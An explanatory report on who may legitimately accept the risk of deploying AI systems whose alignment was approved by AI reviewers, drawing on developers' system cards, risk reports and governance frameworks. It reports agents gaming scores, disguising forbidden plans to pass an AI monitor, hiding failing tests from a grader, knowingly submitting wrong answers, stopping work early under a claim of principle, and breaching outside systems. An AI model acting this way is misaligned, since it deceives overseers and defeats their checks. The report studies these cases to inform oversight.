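# Who may accept the risk of deploying AI systems whose alignment methods were approved by AI

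## What is being decided, and by whom

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Safety researchers often define the problem as getting a system to do what its user wants, according to *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. This definition concerns a system's motives, not its knowledge or morals. An aligned system may be too weak to do its task, and one that runs a phishing campaign for a fraudster is aligned with the fraudster. Assessing danger to the public requires a somewhat wider definition, in which an aligned system behaves as its developers or the public intend.

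An alignment method is a training or design procedure that developers use to produce such behaviour. These methods commonly use reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some behaviours during training and the model comes to repeat them. Such methods can fail without obvious signs. Transformer reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI have exploited loopholes in the measures that their training rewards. A high score therefore does not prove that a method has worked, and someone has to look at the experiments and judge whether it is good enough.

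AI systems now do part of that judging. A reviewer AI (the system that gives the verdict, not the one the method aligns) might read the design of a method, devise tests, run them on models trained with it, and report whether the method is adequate and how much risk remains. A method is AI-approved if people then treat it as adequate wholly or mainly because of that report. It is not AI-approved if the AI only ran the code and drew the graphs for researchers who reached their own view. The case for relying on reviewer AIs starts from a worry about human limits. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led an alignment team at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that people would be unable to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. However, Transformer cites a study in which language models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they were.

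### The method and the deployment

Approving an alignment method and deploying a system aligned with it are separate decisions. The approval covers a procedure that a developer may apply to many systems, while a decision to deploy covers one system with particular abilities, tools, users and safeguards. A developer could be satisfied with a method and still refuse to let the resulting model operate a chemical plant. It could also release a model whose alignment it only partly trusts, because monitoring and limits on access reduce the danger. Still, much of the argument for deployment will usually rest on the method.

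A developer can deploy a system internally, making it available only to its own staff and projects, or publicly, releasing it to customers or to everyone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than on releases. A system used only inside the company can still pose risks outside it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections: sandboxes for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and defences against misuse at scale after release.

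Someone may have to accept a risk before there is any product to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to deploy it.

### Finding and acceptance

Regulators of toxic chemicals faced a similar mix of questions half a century ago. After bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, the US Congress asked for a study of how federal agencies judge such hazards. The National Research Council's resulting report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), separated risk assessment from risk management. Assessors establish whether a substance causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how many people are exposed to it and how much, and how large and how uncertain the risk is. Managers combine that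 result with engineering, economic, social and political considerations to choose what to do.

Approving an AI system also involves both a finding and an acceptance. The finding is a judgement of the residual risk, which is the chance and size of the harm that remains after all safeguards are in place. The acceptance is the decision that people may run that risk. Two people can agree on a finding, such as one chance in 10,000 a year, and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

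The National Research Council wanted agencies to distinguish clearly between assessing risk and managing it, both in their thinking and in their documents. But it advised against giving assessment to a separate organisation, because assessors and managers need to talk to each other. It also acknowledged that assessments involve policy choices when the data are insufficient and someone must choose how to fill the gap. People still disagree about whether any finding can be free of values.

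An organisation needs a criterion to turn a finding into a decision. In the standard sequence that Ziosi and colleagues describe, the organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk in advance, analyses the risk, and compares the two. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses again; if the risk is acceptable, release can go ahead. One common scheme sorts risks into three bands: intolerable risks, negligible risks, and between them risks that the organisation must reduce as far as is reasonably practicable. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a guide that Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, called decisions about acceptable risk an essential step in managing technological hazards.

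Industries differ in who sets the criterion for acceptable risk. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the individual company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's own rules call for more protection or a halt. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies apply these thresholds unevenly and often omit a safety margin for assessment errors.

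### Safety cases

In several industries, the person who decides receives the finding as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the standard definition, a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The practice began in the nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers in these fields start the safety case when development starts and keep it up to date until they take the system out of service.

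*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides an AI safety case into four parts: objectives the system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence that the arguments are true, and the scope within which all this holds. For a weak system, the developer's central argument can be that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. For a stronger one, the developer has to argue that safeguards would stop it from causing one, or that it would not use its abilities that way. This last argument depends directly on the alignment method. Developers can use the safety case to make their own decisions, and regulators can use it to check compliance.

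Whoever writes "safe enough" into the objective has already decided how much risk is tolerable, so a document that appears only to report a finding may also contain a decision to accept risk.

How well safety cases suit AI is unsettled. Ziosi and colleagues observe that engineers designed them for mature technologies, that they lose value when risks are numerous or hard to model, and that they cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of. OpenAI shares some of this doubt. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Six weeks later, according to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), OpenAI said that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. In principle,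 the approver could be a person, a committee or another model.

### A running example

Suppose a developer has built a system, model B, and wants to release it to the public. A reviewer AI, model A, has examined and approved the alignment method used on B. Model A also reports that, with all safeguards in place, the chance that B causes a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year.

In this report, "catastrophe" means an event that kills at least 10,000 people, most of whom never used model B and had no say in its release. The term needs a definition because even one company may use it in more than one way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that its definition of catastrophic risk may differ from the one in the Preparedness Framework.

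At a constant annual risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. The minimum expected toll is one death a year (10,000 deaths times 1 in 10,000), which is less than many ordinary products cause. But the deaths would happen all at once or not at all, and people who care about that will not be satisfied with the average.

The figure also depends on model A's analysis being sound. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that it is, and that the true risk is 1 in 100 a year if it isn't. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or roughly 1 in 5,000 a year, about double A's figure of 1 in 10,000. Anyone who accepts the risk on the basis of A's figure also accepts the risk that A is wrong, unless the figure already includes it.

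The developer could accept the risk, through its chief executive or its board. An agency could also accept it, if a legislature had set one up to license such systems. The third candidate is model A, which would then both estimate the risk and decide that people may be exposed to it.

### How much an AI verdict can weigh

An AI's approval can be advisory, where humans consider its verdict and then decide; default, where the verdict stands unless humans object; or final, where the verdict settles the matter. The word "approved" alone doesn't specify which.

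OpenAI's framework provides a human example of advisory approval. A Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a deployment needs, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If a reviewer AI replaced the group and nothing else changed, the AI's approval would be advisory.

The same AI can have different weights for the finding and for the acceptance.

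| Weight of A's verdict | On the finding | On the acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | People treat 1 in 10,000 as one estimate and settle on their own figure | A recommends release; people decide whether to release B |
| Default | The figure stands unless a human reviewer challenges it in time | B goes out on a set date unless someone with the power to stop it does so |
| Final | Nobody may put another figure in its place | A's decision releases B, and no human objection counts |

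The weights differ in what happens if the humans do nothing. Under advisory approval, B is not deployed. Under default approval, B is deployed, so much depends on how long people have to object and what they get to see. Under final approval, it makes no difference whether they act. The weight in practice may also differ from the weight on paper. A's approval is no longer really advisory if a board has followed A's advice two hundred times in a row and stopped reading the reports.

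### Legitimacy and the three tests

Whether the developer, the agency or model A may accept the risk is a question of legitimacy, the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others. *Legitimacy*, in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, ties the idea to a ruling organisation's standing to exercise its authority and power. In the case of model B, standing is the position that entitles a person or body to accept a risk on behalf of others. Philosophers developed the concept of legitimacy mainly for states, which issue commands and enforce them. A developer that releases a model doesn't command anyone, but it does expose people to a danger they did not choose, which is enough to raise the question of whether it has the right to do so.

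Arguments about the answer keep returning to three tests.

Public authorization is a limited grant of decision-making power by institutions that answer to the people affected. One example would be a statute that lets an agency license systems up to a stated level of risk. The idea rests on John Locke's view that people start with authority over themselves, and that a government has authority only if they have transferred it by consent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010).

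Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to challenge a decision and have it changed. They have it if they can challenge the release of model B in a court that can suspend it, but not if they can only submit a complaints form that nobody with power over the release reads.

Reason-giving is the duty to give the people affected by a decision grounds for it that they can examine. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that even a state that provides security and order must justify how it does so. Neither an unsupported risk estimate, such as 1 in 10,000, nor the word "approved" alone would meet this duty.

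Public trust is different from legitimacy. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" descriptively, for people's belief in an authority, which a poll could measure. Here the word is used in its normative sense, to mean the right to decide for others. People may trust a body that has no right to decide for them, or distrust one that does. A survey showing that most people would rather rely on model A than on the agency would be evidence that they trust A, but it would not settle whether A has the right to decide for them.

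Being correct also doesn't give someone the right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund named this mistake in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a reply to the suggestion that people who know more economics should have more votes. He asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argued that expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable across a wide range of reasonable views, including mistaken ones. A body with every right to decide can also decide badly.

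Some philosophers separate expertise from authority less sharply. On Joseph Raz's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, an authority is legitimate if people comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. If model A estimates danger better than any human institution, then on this account its accuracy has some bearing on its authority. Stephen Darwall objects that Raz conflates expertise with authority. Fabienne Peter discusses the dispute in *Political Authority and Expertise* and adds the practical difficulty that, on many complex political questions, nobody has robust enough expertise.

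If model A accepts the 1 in 10,000 risk inside a company, under no statute, on grounds outsiders cannot see and with no way to appeal, it fails all three tests, as would a chief executive who did the same. It is less clear whether model A would fail if a legislature had given it limited power, anyone could read its grounds, and a court could undo its decision. That depends on whether the tests exclude all acceptance by an AI or only private, unaccountable acceptance.

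## What AI systems now do in approving alignment work

AI systems already devise alignment methods, run much of the testing on new models and comment on the written results before a release. People still decide whether to release the model, and in the documents that describe this work, no AI makes the final decision to accept a risk. Almost all the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so it is less clear how much other developers use AI for this work.

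### Devising methods

Fixing a safety failure used to need a person at nearly every stage, to spot the failure, define the desired behaviour and build the training data, often several times over. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) gives most of that work to an AI agent. The agent starts from one example of bad behaviour, such as a model that abandons a correct answer because the user objects. It writes many variations that might trigger the same failure, adds similar but harmless examples, holds some back for testing, and retrains the model repeatedly with different mixtures of data. A second AI, Claude Sonnet 4, judges the answers. The researchers chose the failures and set the targets, including a failure rate below 5 per cent. On an outside test of sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily), a small open model's score fell from 68 to 42 per cent, where lower is better.

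A month later Anthropic tested whether Claude could come up with its own research ideas. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the test, which used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a workspace, code storage, and access to a shared forum and a server that scored its ideas. The copies worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

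The score was the "performance gap recovered":

(student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (student's best possible result − teacher's result)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong student would get 80 per cent with ideal training. If the student gets 75 per cent after being trained by the teacher, it has recovered three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75. A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0.

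Two human researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising earlier methods and reached 0.23. After five further days, the Claude agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked 800 hours in total, far more than two people could work in a week, so the result is better evidence of the value of cheap, plentiful effort than of talent. Anthropic similarly concludes that running many experiments may make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying.

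The agents' methods worked less well on tasks other than those they were developed on. The best one, developed on chat tasks, scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. The second best made coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. This was only one trial of one method, but it is the result that matters most to anyone considering deploying a system trained this way.

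Some agents also gamed the scoring. On mathematics tasks, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On a coding task, another ran the code it was supposed to assess and read off the result. Anthropic's researchers caught these entries and disqualified them. The researchers had deliberately picked a problem with one objective score, and they acknowledge that most alignment problems are harder to score. If ideas become easy to generate, they expect the bottleneck to move to evaluation, the work of making sure experiments can be trusted.

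### Ten known failures

In August 2026 a second experiment covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests). For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before it had any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and sent the model to a separate program for scoring.

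The score measured how far the method moved the model from its untrained result towards a perfect one. It was the geometric mean of results on three to five public benchmarks, or standard tests, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. A method also failed if it significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

Before an agent could train anything, an AI monitor had to approve its code. The monitor, also Opus 4.8, checked that the method did not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use data from the benchmarks. Another monitor compared the code with the agent's paper and rejected any method that the paper misdescribed. The scoring program rejected every method that had not passed, and an agent that edited its code had to get approval again. The monitors' approval meant only that a method obeyed the rules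 of the experiment.

According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. The chosen methods kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the untrained models in almost every comparison under Petri, an open-source tool that tests models in simulated conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour.

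For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it because the scores are noisy. Researchers at the leading labs might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives. These advantages less easily explain a separate finding, that agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

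The later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner 2026), makes a more modest claim than the August version. Its title drops "reliably" and covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. The main results did not change, and the August abstract had already mentioned this limit. But the August text also claimed that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later text contrasts benchmarks fixed in advance with open-ended human judgement, and no longer calls the benchmarks objective. That is more accurate, because some of them use a language model to grade the answers, and that model, like a human, can make mistakes.

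This evidence also covers only known failures, which limits what anyone could approve based on it. If a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have nothing to measure improvement against. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten had built training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight had disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the AI monitor. None of the 39 became a reported method. Opus 4.8 also did the detecting, so the count includes only cheating it could recognise. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to spell out such plans in their written reasoning, but it warns that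 future models might not do so.

One part of the study resembled ordinary product development. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training procedure. Its best attempt, out of more than 50, used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8 after full production training.

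Anthropic describes Sonnet 5's solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure. Chen and colleagues compare the solution with published procedures for open models, which use roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much data. They caution that they targeted and measured only ten failures. Production training has to address many others, so the 15,000 figure compares a narrow task with a broad one.

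### Testing a new model

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document about how the company tested the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an alignment assessment in which other Claude models did much of the work.

The main part is an automated behavioural audit, in which one model investigates another, the target. The investigator starts from one of about 1,300 scenario descriptions, most of them written by people. It can play the user, write the target's instructions, invent tools and their results, and rewind a conversation to try something else. In some sessions it gives the target real tools on an isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code. A judge model then scores the target's behaviour on several dozen measures, such as deception of users, cooperation with fraud and signs of hidden goals.

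Anthropic ran the scenarios with two investigators, for a total of about 2,600 sessions per model. The investigators were Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safeguards. Opus 4.8 did much better than Opus 4.7 on most measures, but it still occasionally complied with extreme requests, including by giving substantial help to simulated users who were trying to develop biological weapons. Anthropic relies on safeguards outside the model for those cases.

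The two investigators' results generally agreed, and using only one investigator would not have reversed any significant comparison between models. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if different companies had trained them, but Anthropic trained both, as well as the target, so all three could share a blind spot.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Opus 4.8 easily told most of the invented scenarios from records of real use, but had more trouble with those set in a coding sandbox. The problem is worse in later models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute,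 METR and Frontier Design also tested the model before release, so the evidence did not come only from Anthropic and its own systems.

Anthropic also used AI to look for problems during the training of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 summarised a sample of several hundred thousand transcripts and rated them for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training. The most notable result was that in about one episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 tried to work out what would please a grader, even where that departed from the purpose of the task. In some of these episodes, it submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

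People could not have done this review by reading every transcript. Anthropic estimates that experts spent over a hundred hours on the whole alignment investigation, and a hundred hours spread over 300,000 transcripts would leave 1.2 seconds for each. The researchers therefore depend on Opus 4.7 to direct them to the right transcripts, and if it leaves something important out of a summary, they may never learn of it.

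AI graders can also be fooled. In one case from Anthropic's internal use, an AI grader was meant to keep Opus 4.8 from stopping work while tests were still failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind the grader's messages and made a plan that relied on the grader seeing only the last 400 kilobytes of the record. It stopped writing the word "failed" and generated enough passing results to push the failures out of view. Anthropic's automated monitoring detected this, and the company describes such behaviour as very rare. The case shows why a grader's verdict needs a check that the model being assessed cannot influence.

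Anthropic has given similar advice to other developers. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company says that decisions about whether a model is ready to launch can depend on the quality of the tests, and recommends checking AI graders against human experts.

### Reviewing the written assessment

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a nearly finished draft of the alignment section of the Opus 4.8 card to review. The card includes the review under the heading "Claude's review of this assessment" and describes the exercise as an experimental source of additional assurance.

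Mythos Preview had access to many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, which contained the vast majority of the staff's discussion of the assessment. It could also direct other AI agents to investigate specific points. Anthropic asked it to compare the draft with the internal discussions and report any material misrepresentation, missing concern or other important shortcoming. Anthropic also asked for a short, publishable opinion that left out competitively sensitive information and details that could help people misuse the model.

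Anthropic asked Mythos Preview whether the draft fairly represented what the staff believed, which a draft can do even if the staff are wrong. This is a narrower job than model A has in the running example. Anthropic did not ask Mythos Preview how likely Opus 4.8 was to cause a catastrophe, whether its alignment method was adequate or whether the company should release it.

Mythos Preview called the draft "broadly accurate and candid" and found no false statements or omissions in bad faith. It did have three criticisms:

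- The draft concluded that the speculation about graders had not affected Opus 4.8's outward behaviour, but no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, where a model behaves well in training for the sake of the reward.
- Staff had discussed a pattern in which Opus 4.8 stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. The draft did not clearly connect the reports from users with evidence from inside the model that it was aware of taking a shortcut.
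- One claim about late training needed confirmation that someone had checked the version Anthropic was about to ship.

Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed in the published card that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming, but it released the model without them. The reviewer had found a gap in the evidence but had no power to delay the release until someone filled it.

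The reviewer was also not very independent. Mythos Preview had been one of the two investigators in the behavioral audit, so it was commenting on an assessment based partly on its own work. Anthropic also had to tell it to avoid discussion of earlier reviews. Without that instruction, it found its review of the Opus 4.7 card and produced a very similar text.

In the Opus 4.7 review, according to the technology site All Things How, Mythos Preview had also noted that Anthropic put the assessment together under time pressure, that questions about the model's awareness of tests remained open, and that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed then too. It has since made the review a regular feature, with a section of the same name in the cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

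Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, extends the practice to a document closer to the decision. The report covers the overall risk from the company's models and includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Its argument about misalignment is a chain of claims, much like a safety case. One claim, based on the alignment assessment, is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely. The AI-run tests therefore support the company's conclusion about catastrophic risk, though no AI signs it.

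### Who makes the decision

In Anthropic's process for Opus 4.8, experts write up what they have found about the model's capabilities, and colleagues comment. The process ends when the Responsible Scaling Officer, a company official, makes the "ultimate determination" of how the model changes the latest Risk Report's analysis. That determination is a finding, and the company accepts the risk separately, by deciding to release the model.

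The weight of the AI's verdict differs from step to step:

| Step | What the AI does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Devising a method | Proposes methods and tries them out | Advisory: scores and human checks determine which results the researchers report |
| Admitting a method to scoring in the August experiment | Approves or rejects the code | Final for that version of the code, but only on whether it follows the rules |
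| Auditing behaviour and reviewing training | Rates conversations and summarises transcripts | Advisory for the overall finding; default for records that nobody opens |
| Reviewing the written assessment | Looks for errors and omissions | Advisory |
| Accepting the risk | Makes no decision | None |

Anthropic treats the scores as evidence for its staff to weigh, and does not itself classify the audit as partly default. But if a judge model rates a conversation as harmless and no researcher reads it, the rating stands. Across thousands of sessions, most ratings will probably stand for that reason. An AI could therefore determine much of a finding without anyone having decided to give it that role.

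AI systems have not taken over the acceptance of risk in the same way. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. The company judged that the risk was still acceptable and released the models.

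The criteria for that step are unclear even though humans control it. The blogger thezvi complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card for the November models, that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. He agrees with most of the decisions, including the tentative one that misalignment risk remains low. He objects to the one on AI research, where Anthropic said that using the model internally did not double the pace of its progress. METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times for a similarly capable internal model, with a margin of error that included 2. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed that, based on what it expected from future models, it had determined that the threshold was met.

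Under a policy that chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, Anthropic also waits at least two weeks after it finishes training a model before using it to help train the next one, according to *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. The delay gives people time to examine a model before it influences another.

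## The view that the developer may accept the risk

Developers already accept the risk of their own systems, mostly without asking anyone's permission. One argument for letting them do so is that nobody understands a system better than the company that built it. Companies are also usually free to sell what they make, provided they pay for any damage it causes. If a careful company holds back, careless ones may deploy their systems instead. Developers can also say that they answer to the public, because they publish their policies and let outsiders check their work.

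### Knowledge, liberty and competition

The developer of model B has its training data, its discarded versions and the records of the employees who have used it. An agency that wanted to check the figure of 1 in 10,000 would first have to ask the developer for most of this. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. But the developer has less of an advantage when other organisations use the model. Anthropic acknowledges in its February 2026 Risk Report that it knows less about how other organisations use Claude Opus 4.6 than about how its own staff do.

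The argument from liberty compares a model to other products. A company doesn't ask the public before it sells a new ladder or accounting program, but if someone gets hurt, a court can make the company pay. AI developers face lawsuits too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

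The competition argument is that a developer that refuses to accept a risk and pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer. As Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?*, each company can slow only its own work.

Anthropic uses this idea in its risk reports. It estimates the "marginal" risk that its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and the "absolute" risk that the whole industry would create if every developer had similar models and practices. Anthropic concluded in February that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying in business lets it do useful things, such as informing the world about AI and making safer practices feasible.

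Whether this argument works for model B depends on the rival. Suppose a competitor has a model C with a catastrophe risk of 3 in 10,000 a year. If releasing B keeps C off the market, the risk falls to 1 in 10,000. If C comes out anyway and people use both, the total rises to about 4 in 10,000. The developer has to estimate how safe C is and whether releasing B would keep C off the market, and it has a commercial interest in both estimates.

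### How the companies decide

At OpenAI, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before external release. In its November 2026 post on managing frontier risk, OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" be involved in these decisions, so it does not commit there to consulting the group every time. OpenAI's update on its voluntary commitments (2025) gave the board committee the power to delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns. Management can still overrule the advisory group, a power that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing.

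OpenAI can also change the criteria. The Decoder reported that the company's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the existing thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new safeguards may well be tougher than the old ones, as OpenAI said, but the same company writes the criteria, applies them and decides when to revise them.

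The process does sometimes stop work. On 20 September, a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3 took effect in February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months. The reports also cover models that the company uses only internally. In the first report, Anthropic rated the risk from models automating research as "very low". It rated the risks of sabotage by models and of help with known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk of help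 with novel ones as "low", with substantial uncertainty.

The same version weakened Anthropic's promise to pause. Earlier versions had committed the company to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to reverse this change, and finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The competition argument affects the rules as well as individual releases. A company that accepts it can't promise in advance to stop, because stopping may later look pointless.

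### How answerable the developers are

Published policies give outsiders a standard to hold a company to. New legislation increasingly builds these policies into reporting requirements, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed the policies of twelve companies. OpenAI (2026) wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. However, the Future of Life Institute finds that companies' policies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. It could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the agreement of senior executives.

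#### METR's review of Anthropic

A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is a good test of what outside scrutiny can do. METR examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of 16 Anthropic staff.

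METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and criticised its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all answered "no" to a question, as many as 17 per cent of a large workforce might still answer "yes" (at 95 per cent confidence). With 15 answers the limit is 18 per cent, so the miscount hardly affects the statistics. It is more worrying because it suggests that Anthropic did not check a document about catastrophic risk carefully enough.

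METR also pointed out that Anthropic's argument concentrated on full automation, but AI could become dangerous earlier by greatly speeding up AI research while people still did part of it.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence Anthropic published.

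Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, and METR expected the company to revise the report in response. This scrutiny is useful, and few companies in any industry invite it. But Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6. If METR had found the risk unacceptable, it could have published that opinion, but Anthropic would still have decided whether to withdraw the model.

#### OpenAI's embedded assessors

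In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar promise on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Their terms differ a good deal:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
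|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to and can withhold some information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run; narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
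| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks this matters because employees tell assessors what the assessors have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

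Apollo's publication terms are better than the access terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers can at least learn that something is missing.

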